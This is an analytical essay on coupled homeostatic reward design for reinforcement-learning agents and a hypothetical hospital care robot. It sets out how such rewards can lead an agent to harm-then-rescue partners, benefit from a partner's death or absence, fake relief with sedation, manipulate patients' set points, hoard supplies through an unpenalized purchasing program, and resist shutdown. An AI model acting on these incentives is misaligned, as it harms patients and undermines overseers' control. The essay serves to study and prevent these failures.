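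The homeostatic formula is slightly stricter here than ordinary reward shaping, where the harm and the cure would cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can bring a positive shaping reward, but no policy can increase its discounted return by looping.

However, the loss is only 0.005 per unit of drive when γ is 0.99. Pushing a partner from its set point to 0.3 below it raises the partner's drive by 0.09, so the agent loses 0.00045 by harming the partner and then restoring it. If the designer also gives a bonus for each rescue, 0.0005 is enough to make the harm worthwhile, provided the acts themselves take no effort.

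The incentive also reverses if the program sets negative rewards to zero, which a designer might do to avoid punishing the agent for misfortunes it didn't cause. The agent then gets no penalty for harming the partner and receives γw for every unit it cures. If it repeats the 0.3 push and the cure for ever, with each cycle taking two steps, its return is about 2.2. Reducing negative rewards can also be enough to reverse the incentive. With γ at 0.99, the cycle has a positive return if losses count for less than 99 per cent as much as gains.

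The basic fix is to count rises and falls in the partner's drive equally and give no separate bonus for rescues. The agent will then receive negative rewards for accidents and illnesses beyond its control, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions mattered.

A designer who wants a stronger deterrent could lower γ. At 0.9, the penalty for harm followed at once by a cure is ten times as large, but the weight of relief ten steps away drops to 0.17. The designer could also add a penalty for harm the agent itself causes, but this requires a reliable way to work out who caused what, and it would discourage painful treatments that leave the partner better off.

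### A missing partner

A program needs some value for the partner's drive after the partner has died or left. Setting it to zero is dangerous, though it is an obvious choice because a missing partner has no measurable need.

Suppose the partner is 0.6 short of its set point, so its drive is 0.36 and its share of the coupled drive is 0.18. Feeding it back to its set point earns the agent a total reward of 0.18, before discounting. If the partner disappears and the program replaces its drive with zero, the agent receives the same 0.18 in a single step. The disappearance then leaves the agent with more reward than feeding does, because a fed partner gets hungry again and lowers the agent's later reward. The agent could avoid the same later losses if a healthy partner disappeared.

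The simulations didn't have this problem. Yoshida and Man ended the episode when either agent died, which left the partner's last drive uncompensated. Sanyal let the episode continue so that its ending couldn't create a hidden incentive. In his equations, a partner with zero energy still counts as distressed.

Programmers who know the literature on reward shaping might introduce the error deliberately. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the exact amount that shaping adds to the return when an episode ends after T steps:

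γ^T × final potential − initial potential

The agent can't change the initial potential, but it may be able to influence the final one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in every final state, since any other value could change which policy is best. This is good advice if the potential only helps the agent learn some other task. But the partner's drive is part of the task, so it should influence which policy is best, and setting it to zero at death removes the reason to keep the partner alive.

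Freezing a dead partner's drive at its last value only partly fixes the problem. The agent then gets no immediate reward when a hungry partner dies. But if the agent kills a partner that is at its set point, the partner's drive stays at zero and the agent no longer has to feed it.

A safer rule assigns a dead partner a drive at least as high as that of the worst state a living partner can be in. In Yoshida and Man's grid, that minimum would be 1. The death of a partner 0.6 below its set point would then give the agent a reward of −0.32 instead of 0.18, and the death of a healthy partner would give it −0.5.

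But this repair gives the agent a reason to prolong the partner's life in any condition, since no amount of suffering counts as worse than death. It also requires the program to distinguish death from departure. If every absence counts as death, the agent loses 0.5 when a healthy partner goes home, which is ten times the reward for a meal when the agent is 0.3 short. The agent would then have a strong reason to stop the partner from leaving. Freezing the drive is probably better for departures, although the agent would still have some reason to encourage a well-fed partner to leave.

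### Looking away

The same mistake can occur without anyone dying. If the agent has to observe its partner to calculate the partner's drive, and the program sets that drive to zero when the agent can't see the partner, turning away from a partner 0.6 short brings a reward of 0.18. Turning back costs 0.18, but that loss comes later, so it counts for less. The agent gains by looking away for a while, and gains most by never looking back. Meeting a hungry stranger would also count as a loss, so the agent would have a reason to avoid places where it might meet one.

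In Batson's experiments, most people who felt mainly distress left when leaving was easy. An agent of this kind would also leave, for the simpler reason that leaving would cut off the signal that lowers its reward. Yoshida and Man's coupled Possessors could not leave in this way, because the program gave them the Partner's energy or its expression at every step.

One simple fix is for the agent to remember its last observation, which removes the reward for turning away from a hungry partner. But the agent could then feed the partner, observe it at its set point and leave for good, while the remembered drive stays at zero. The remembered state therefore has to change as the partner's real state probably does. In the grid task, for example, the estimate of the Partner's energy should fall by 0.003 per step until the Possessor looks again.

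Even then, the common shortcut of squaring a single best estimate of the partner's need would penalize looking. Suppose the agent thinks its unseen partner is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 short. Its best estimate is 0.3, and squaring that gives a drive of 0.09. When it looks, it will find a drive of either 0.01 or 0.25, which averages 0.13. Looking raises the coupled drive by 0.02 on average, and the increase grows with the agent's uncertainty. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder also produces a single estimate, which the program then squares. This did no harm in their tasks because the Possessor couldn't choose whether to observe the Partner.

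The remedy is to calculate the drive for each possible state and average the results. The unseen partner then has a drive of 0.13 from the start, and looking brings no reward or loss on average. The agent still has a reason to look, because it can feed the partner better if it knows how hungry the partner is.

The agent needs a reasonable model of how its partner's needs change out of sight, including how uncertain to be about them. If the model underestimates the partner's hunger, the agent is still rewarded for neglect. If it overestimates hunger, the agent will spend time and food on partners who are doing well, and may constantly interrupt them to check.

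### Agents coupled to each other

So far only one agent has been coupled. If both are, each can respond either to the other's own drive or to the other's coupled drive. The second option may seem more considerate, because it includes everything that counts for the partner. But the partner's coupled drive already includes the first agent's. If C₁ and C₂ are the coupled drives and D₁ and D₂ the agents' own drives, then

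C₁ = D₁ + wC₂

C₂ = D₂ + wC₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

C₁ = (D₁ + wD₂) / (1 − w²)

Every coupled drive is 1/(1 − w²) times as large as it would be if each agent were coupled only to its partner's own drive. This factor is 1.33 when w is 0.5, about 5.3 when it is 0.9, and about 50 when it is 0.99. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, derive the same form for two people who care about each other's total utility. If their weights are a and b, the denominator is 1 − ab, and ab has to be below 1, so one person can care about the other very strongly if the other cares only a little in return.

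In a pair, the agents still weigh their own and each other's needs in the original proportion, so the sharing rule doesn't change. But other parts of the reward lose influence. When w is 0.9, a penalty for effort or a reward for an assigned task has about a fifth of the influence it had before.

At a weight of 1, the equations generally have no solution. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, illustrate this with an example from the economist David Pearce, in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. Above 1, a solution exists again but has the wrong sign. With w at 2, the formula for coupled drive becomes

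C₁ = −(D₁ + 2D₂) / 3

An agent with this drive would be rewarded for making both bodies worse. Pearce attributes this to adjustments that never settle down. If one person's utility falls by 1, the other's falls by 2, the first person's falls by a further 4, and so on. A program that solves the equations directly would return the negative number without showing this instability, while one that updates each drive in turn would show the adjustments growing without limit.

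The larger the group, the lower the weight at which the coupling fails. If each of N agents gives the same weight w to every other agent's coupled drive, w(N − 1) has to be below 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore works for a pair, but with three agents the equations have no general solution. With four, they have a solution, but it makes each agent's coupled drive equal to minus two thirds of the other agents' combined drives. An agent's own hunger then has no effect on its reward, and it earns reward by making the others hungrier.

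*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies such systems using matrices in which each diagonal entry is larger, in absolute value, than the other entries in its row combined. Here, that condition means the weights an agent gives to all the others must add up to less than 1.

Even below the limit, agents in a group don't weight each other's drives as the designer set them. With three agents and w at 0.4, each agent counts another's drive at two thirds of its own, because the other's need also affects it through the third agent. A designer who tested a pair and then added a third agent would see considerably more generous behaviour.

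The simplest repair is to couple each agent only to the others' own drives, as in Yoshida and Man's formula. No agent's coupled drive then depends on another's coupled drive, so the equations have a solution at any weight. The drawback is that an agent ignores whatever its partner suffers on behalf of others. If a parent is well fed and its child is starving, an agent coupled only to the parent's own drive would treat the parent as having no need. A designer who finds that unacceptable could let coupled drives depend on each other and keep the total of each agent's weights below 1, but in a group of 101 agents with equal weights, each weight would have to be less than 0.01.

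Ray and Vohra prove that if people affect one another only through their levels of utility, and the system is stable, then in every equilibrium nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. The theorem doesn't cover agents that hand each other food, because passing a meal directly changes the other's body, so it doesn't make careful design unnecessary for them. Heifetz and colleagues use this kind of direct effect to explain why earlier work on gift-giving among three people found inefficient outcomes.

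That can happen when two coupled helpers have one hungry partner. Each helper gets the same reward from the partner's recovery whoever provides the meal, but only the provider gives up its own meal. Suppose both helpers are 0.3 short, the partner is 0.5 short, and each helper has one meal and is rewarded only for reducing its own drive and the partner's. A helper gets a reward of 0.05 for eating its meal and 0.045 for passing it to the partner, so both eat. If one passed its meal and the other ate, their rewards would total 0.14 instead of 0.10, and the partner would also be better off.

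## What a designer has to specify

Suppose a hospital wants a care robot whose reward includes its patients' needs. Someone has to choose several numbers before the coupled drive can produce a reward, and in a hospital most of those choices are about how to treat people.

The robot has one need of its own, battery charge, and is x short of full. The patient's needs include nourishment, water and freedom from pain, with deviations y₁, y₂ and so on. If the deviations are squared, the robot's drive is

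D = x² + w(ρ₁y₁² + ρ₂y₂² + …)

Here w is the coupling weight and each ρ is the importance of one need. Candia-Rivera also weights the variables of a single agent by importance. The examples below use invented quantities. Unless stated otherwise, w is 0.5 and every ρ is 1.

### The patient who refuses food

Suppose a patient is 0.4 below his set point for nourishment and refuses food. A meal that raises his level by 0.1 gives the robot a reward of 0.035 whether he eats it willingly or the robot force-feeds him, because the drive depends only on his level of nourishment afterwards. He may be fasting for religious reasons or on hunger strike, or he may be dying, and people close to death often stop wanting food. A set point meant for a healthy adult would count him as underfed in all these cases.

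Yoshida and Man write that homeostatic parameters "are not arbitrarily defined" but are fundamental to whether an agent can survive and function. That is reasonable for a robot's battery, but a patient may care about other things more than survival. His doctor, his family and the robot's manufacturer might each choose a different set point than he would, and the formula works with any of these set points.

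A designer could add a penalty of 0.05 for each meal given by force. A robot that plans one step ahead would then respect the patient's refusal until he was more than 0.55 short, and force-feed him after that. A strict rule that the robot may offer food but never force it would protect him better. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) compares safety requirements to the constraints in an optimisation problem, and argues that some should be hard limits while others can be relaxed up to a point. But with a hard limit on force, the robot still gains from nagging the patient or hiding food in his tea, so the designer also has to decide what counts as consent.

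Letting the patient choose his set point solves part of the problem, but it gives the robot a reason to influence his choice. Suppose his level is 0.6 and the robot persuades him to lower his set point from 1.0 to 0.7. His share of the coupled drive falls from 0.08 to 0.005, so the robot gets a reward of 0.075 for the conversation, more than twice the reward for a meal.

The program could remove this reward by using the new set point to calculate the drive both before and after the change. The robot would then gain by making patients want more. If it persuaded a well-fed patient to raise his target from 1.0 to 1.3, it would incur no penalty for the deviation this created, and could receive a reward of 0.045 for feeding him up to the new target. It therefore seems better for the patient to agree his set points with a nurse when the robot isn't there, although the robot could still influence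 him between those meetings.

The robot also gets no reward for anything the designer leaves out. If the drive includes nourishment but not exercise or boredom, the robot has a small reason to keep the patient in bed, because walking uses the patient's energy.

### When more is too much

The designer also has to decide whether a surplus counts as a deviation. It does in Yoshida and Man's squared drive, but Sanyal's controller counts only shortages. The choice matters most when the patient's need is uncertain. Suppose the patient is equally likely to have eaten lunch, which would put him at his set point, or to have missed it, which would leave him 0.2 short. The robot can give him a meal of 0.2.

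| How the drive treats a surplus | Average reward for the extra meal |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.01 |
| Counts it like a shortage | 0 |
| Counts it twice as much | −0.01 |

A robot that ignores surpluses will always serve a second lunch. That might be acceptable with soup, but too small a dose of an opioid painkiller leaves the patient in pain, and too large a dose can stop his breathing. Candia-Rivera's asymmetric penalties would let a designer penalize an overdose more heavily than an underdose.

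Some good things have no natural upper limit. If the robot's set point for how far a patient can walk is 50 metres, a patient who recovers well enough to walk 80 has moved away from the target, and the robot has a reason to hold him back. Pihlakas reserves set points mainly for bodily needs and uses diminishing returns for open-ended goals, so each further gain is worth less but is never penalized. Walking distance seems to belong with the open-ended goals, at least until the patient overexerts himself.

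### One scale for different bodies

To add up several deviations, the designer has to put them on a common scale. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "commensurating function" for a rule that combines several objectives into one. In the coupled drive, the choice of units partly determines how much each deviation counts. Suppose the robot has used a fifth of its battery. Its deviation is 0.2 if the designer measures it as a share of the whole battery, but 0.4 as a share of the half that the robot can safely use. The second measure makes the robot's own drive four times as large, which has the same effect on its choices as cutting w from 0.5 to 0.125.

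Yoshida and Man used the same range for both agents, with death at a distance of 1 from the set point. That works for two identical simulated bodies, but it doesn't suit a robot and a hospital patient, because the hospital can recharge a flat battery but can't revive a patient who has starved to death. If the robot feels nothing, its low battery isn't a hardship to weigh against the patient's hunger, so the coupling weight only determines how much maintenance matters relative to care.

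The comparison between two patients is real, and economists have debated it for almost a century. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can establish whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but didn't think science could refute him. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but as an ethical assumption rather than a finding.

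In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To set them, he relied on people's ability to imagine having someone else's position and tastes. He thought people could do this because they are psychologically similar.

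Harsanyi's result gives a designer some reason to add the patients' drives instead of combining them under a shared root. In the earlier example, a robot with a shared root chooses a 60 per cent chance of removing two deviations over halving them for certain, although each patient's own squared drive favours the certain treatment.

The weights remain an ethical choice. A hospital can follow Robbins and treat equal clinical measurements as equal needs, but a pain score of 6 may mean different things for two patients. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* recommends measuring each objective separately so people can see the trade-offs. A care robot that did this would show staff each patient's deviations as well as the combined drive.

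### Twenty patients

With several patients, the designer has to choose between giving each one a fixed weight and dividing a fixed total weight among them. Suppose the robot can spend an hour either charging its battery by 0.1 or raising one patient's nourishment by 0.1. With one patient weighted at 0.5, a robot that is 0.3 short of full charge charges itself unless the patient's nourishment is more than 0.55 short.

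If the designer divides the same 0.5 among twenty patients, each has a weight of 0.025. Looking one step ahead, the robot will leave its charger for a starving patient only when its battery is within about 0.07 of full. If each patient instead has a weight of 0.5, the threshold for helping any one of them stays at 0.55, but the benefit of an act that helps the whole ward is counted twenty times, once for each patient. The robot might then drain its battery to run a heater for everyone, even if that left it unable to deliver dinner. To avoid this, the robot must be able to plan as far ahead as dinner.

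Squaring each patient's shortfall gives priority to the worst-off patient. One patient who is 0.6 short adds as much to the drive as 36 patients who are each 0.1 short, and the robot gets 11 times as much reward for giving him a meal as for giving one to any of the others. But if he has trouble swallowing and takes 12 times as long to feed, the robot gets more reward per hour by feeding the others first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long he can wait, which the robot would have to predict.

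A patient whom nobody can help causes difficulty only if the designer takes one square root of the sum of all the patients' squared deviations. If one patient has an incurable deviation of 0.8 and another is 0.3 short of food, a meal that cuts the shortfall to 0.2 lowers that root by about 0.03. Without the incurable patient, the same meal would lower it by 0.1. The robot therefore has less reason to feed one patient because it can't cure another. Adding the patients' separate drives avoids this, because the incurable patient then contributes a constant, which doesn't affect how much a meal lowers the total.

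### Reading a patient's face

Yoshida and Man's self-decoder, which learns from an agent's own expressions, relies on both agents expressing the same need in the same way. Yoshida and Man cite research on the faces of mice and monkeys as support for the idea that expressions reveal internal states. But those animals have a common ancestor and similar facial muscles, whereas a robot with a low battery has no facial expression comparable to a patient's grimace.

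Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (*Artificial Empathy*, 2026) use an agent's knowledge of itself differently, to work out what another agent is trying to do. They began with an agent trained to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. A system based on this agent watched a second agent head for one edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. The system learned to imitate the second agent, and after 35 episodes it performed far better than a random walk.

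This approach could help with the patient who refuses food, since it would treat pushing the plate away as evidence of what he wants. But the two agents in the experiment had the same design and acted in the same kind of grid. Kuhn and colleagues say they chose a structurally similar agent by hand and haven't tested less similar ones. They also haven't yet combined the inferred goals with the agent's own. A robot would still need a way to distinguish a patient who doesn't want food from one who is too confused to recognise it.

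The more practical option is probably to train the decoder on people, using their own reports of hunger and pain as the correct answers. But the training data would then come from patients who can report how they feel, and the robot would need the decoder most for those who can't.

Errors in the decoder are especially harmful because they enter the reward. A robot that misjudges the position of a door bumps into the frame and can learn from the failure. But if its decoder always reads a patient as 0.2 better fed than he is, the robot stops feeding him when he is still 0.2 short and is rewarded as if he had had enough. Further training then makes it more consistent at underfeeding him. Someone has to check the decoder against independent information, such as blood tests or a nurse's assessment.

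The robot may also be able to change the expression without changing the need. Suppose it judges pain by facial movement and reads a patient as 0.6 from the set point. A sedative that relaxes his face but leaves him in pain would earn the robot the same reward, 0.18, as real relief. Unlike a robot that looks away, this one would keep watching the patient but detect no pain. Agents can also fake their own signals. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), language-model agents sharing a resource claimed more than they needed.

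### Should the robot have needs of its own?

The first term in the formula, x², rewards the robot for maintaining its own charge, which can conflict with meeting the patient's needs. If a nurse unplugs the robot for maintenance and its charge falls from the set point to 0.3 below, it loses 0.09 in reward. Feeding a patient who is 0.3 short earns it only 0.025. The robot therefore has a reason to stay plugged in, even if maintenance would benefit the patient.

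Under the basic formula, a fully charged robot loses nothing on its own account when it is permanently shut down, because its deviation is zero. But if the designer counts permanent shutdown as the worst possible deviation, as seemed sensible for a patient's death, shutting down a fully charged robot would carry a penalty of 1, or forty times the reward for that meal.

Some researchers nevertheless think that a machine needs a stake in its own survival before it can care about anyone else's. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed giving robots bodies that can come to harm, along with empathy to keep them from harming people to preserve themselves. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues suggest that alignment and safety could emerge if people and machines were both sensitive to homeostatic variables. They cite Yoshida and Man's simulations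 in support, but those show the effect of coupling and don't test whether the helper needs a drive of its own.

Christov-Moore and colleagues add an argument about irreversible actions, such as smashing a glass jar as opposed to taking off its lid. They expect an agent that can suffer permanent damage to learn caution about drastic actions in general. They also think people would find such an agent easier to understand, because it would share their basic situation. In reply to the worry about shutdown, they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than a vulnerable one, which may accept correction because it shares people's priorities.

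Experience of damage would plausibly teach a robot which actions are hard to undo. But permanent shutdown is about as irreversible as anything can be for the robot, so the same caution gives it a strong reason to resist being shut down. Sharing people's situation doesn't guarantee that the robot shares their interests either, because two hungry agents with one meal can understand each other and still both want it.

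A battery gauge may also not provide the relevant kind of vulnerability. In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026), Damasio says that one can disconnect a robot or destroy it with an axe, but that it doesn't grow, decline and die as a living body does. He allows that designers might program decay into a robot. Adding x² to the drive won't produce care if care depends on the vulnerability of living things.

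A designer could instead leave out the robot's own term and reward it only for the patient's recovery. *The Resource Frame*, an essay on how AI differs from evolved intelligence, argues that people expect AI to behave like a creature because every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution. AI develops under different pressures, so a designer needn't assume it must have an animal's drives. A robot without a set point for charge could still learn to recharge, because it can't deliver dinner with a flat battery.

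In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, a Possessor rewarded only for the Partner's condition would earn the most reward by starving. Passing food at every step keeps the Partner's energy High, whereas eating risks letting it fall. The Possessor would therefore pass all its food until its own energy had been Low for ten steps, which ends the episode for both agents. Ending the episode would not reduce its reward, because the program then stops counting the Partner's hunger.

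Such a robot has a reason to maintain itself only if its program counts the hunger the patient would feel after the robot stopped working. The robot then also has a reason to resist being switched off, even though self-preservation isn't one of its goals, unless it predicts that somebody else will care for the patient equally well.

As a compromise, the designer could keep counting the patient's need after a breakdown but freeze it at its current value when an authorised person switches the robot off. The robot would then have some reason to finish feeding a hungry patient before shutdown, and a slight reason to get itself switched off right after a meal, before the patient got hungry again. Both incentives are easier to manage than a robot that treats its own shutdown as the worst possible outcome. I think coupling without self-needs is therefore the better starting point for a care robot,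 at least until an experiment shows that a helper's own vulnerability improves its care.

### Are goals with a set point safer?

A goal with a set point can be fully achieved, and it can also be overshot. Pihlakas argues that this gives an agent less incentive to take extreme actions in pursuit of more. The formula partly supports this, because the total reward the robot can get from the patient's recovery is no larger than his share of the initial drive, however much food the robot controls.

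Pihlakas tested whether agents can learn such goals in small grid worlds. He trained agents with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for about a million steps per trial. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini and a program with hand-written rules. In the tests with bodily needs, agents lost points for having too little food or water and, except in the sharing test, for having too much. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

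| | Unlimited food | Food need | Food and water needs | Sharing food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 | −87.45 |
| Best trained agent | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 | −81.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 | 11.35 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 | 41.50 |

The best trained agent was nearly perfect when more food was always better, but did no better than chance once it could eat too much. GPT-4o mini did reasonably well at sharing, the only one of the three tests of bodily need that didn't penalize overeating. This suggests that overeating was the model's main problem, although Pihlakas ran it only once on each test.

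Yoshida's simulated animals did learn to regulate two nutrients, so reinforcement learning can handle the task. The reward design may explain part of the difference. Yoshida rewarded each fall in drive, whereas Pihlakas penalised agents for every step they spent outside the safe range, which can make it harder for them to learn which action helped. Pihlakas also mentions agents that did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the rest, which would be unacceptable in a hospital.

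*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only numbers. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a bodily variable with a target of 100, while random changes pushed the variable up or down. The model couldn't lower the variable, so after an overshoot it had to wait. It could see all its earlier actions and rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 steps.

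Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target. With two independent variables, they often handled both well for a while, then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished with one variable 10,978 above its target and the other 3 above. By then it was earning 325 points for consumption and losing about 110,000 for excess on the same step.

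Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions. They also hypothesize that training with simple weighted sums of rewards teaches models to pursue one goal at the expense of the others. They did not test these explanations, and they report no overall failure rate. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The experimenters in *BioBlue* described a homeostatic reward to the models but did not train them on it. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on a language model to respect set points described to it, but they are weaker evidence about agents trained to reduce a drive. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the readings could come from another body, such as a person's, in which case the runaway variable might be a patient's dose of medicine.

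Even an agent that has learned its set points perfectly may make unlimited efforts to secure them. Suppose a missed food delivery would leave the patient 0.6 short of his set point, at a loss of 0.18 to the robot, and the chance of this is 1 in 100. The expected loss is 0.0018. If each extra store of food cuts the remaining chance to a tenth, the first store reduces the expected loss by 0.00162 and the second by 0.000162. Each further store helps less, but the reduction never reaches zero. A robot that incurs no penalty for building stores will therefore keep building them, and may take food from other wards, even while its patient is at his set point.

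A penalty of 0.001 per store would stop the robot after the first. The designer also has to choose this penalty and make it cover work that the robot passes on to others. If the robot can order supplies through a purchasing program whose work isn't penalized, it can stay idle while the program fills the basement with soup.
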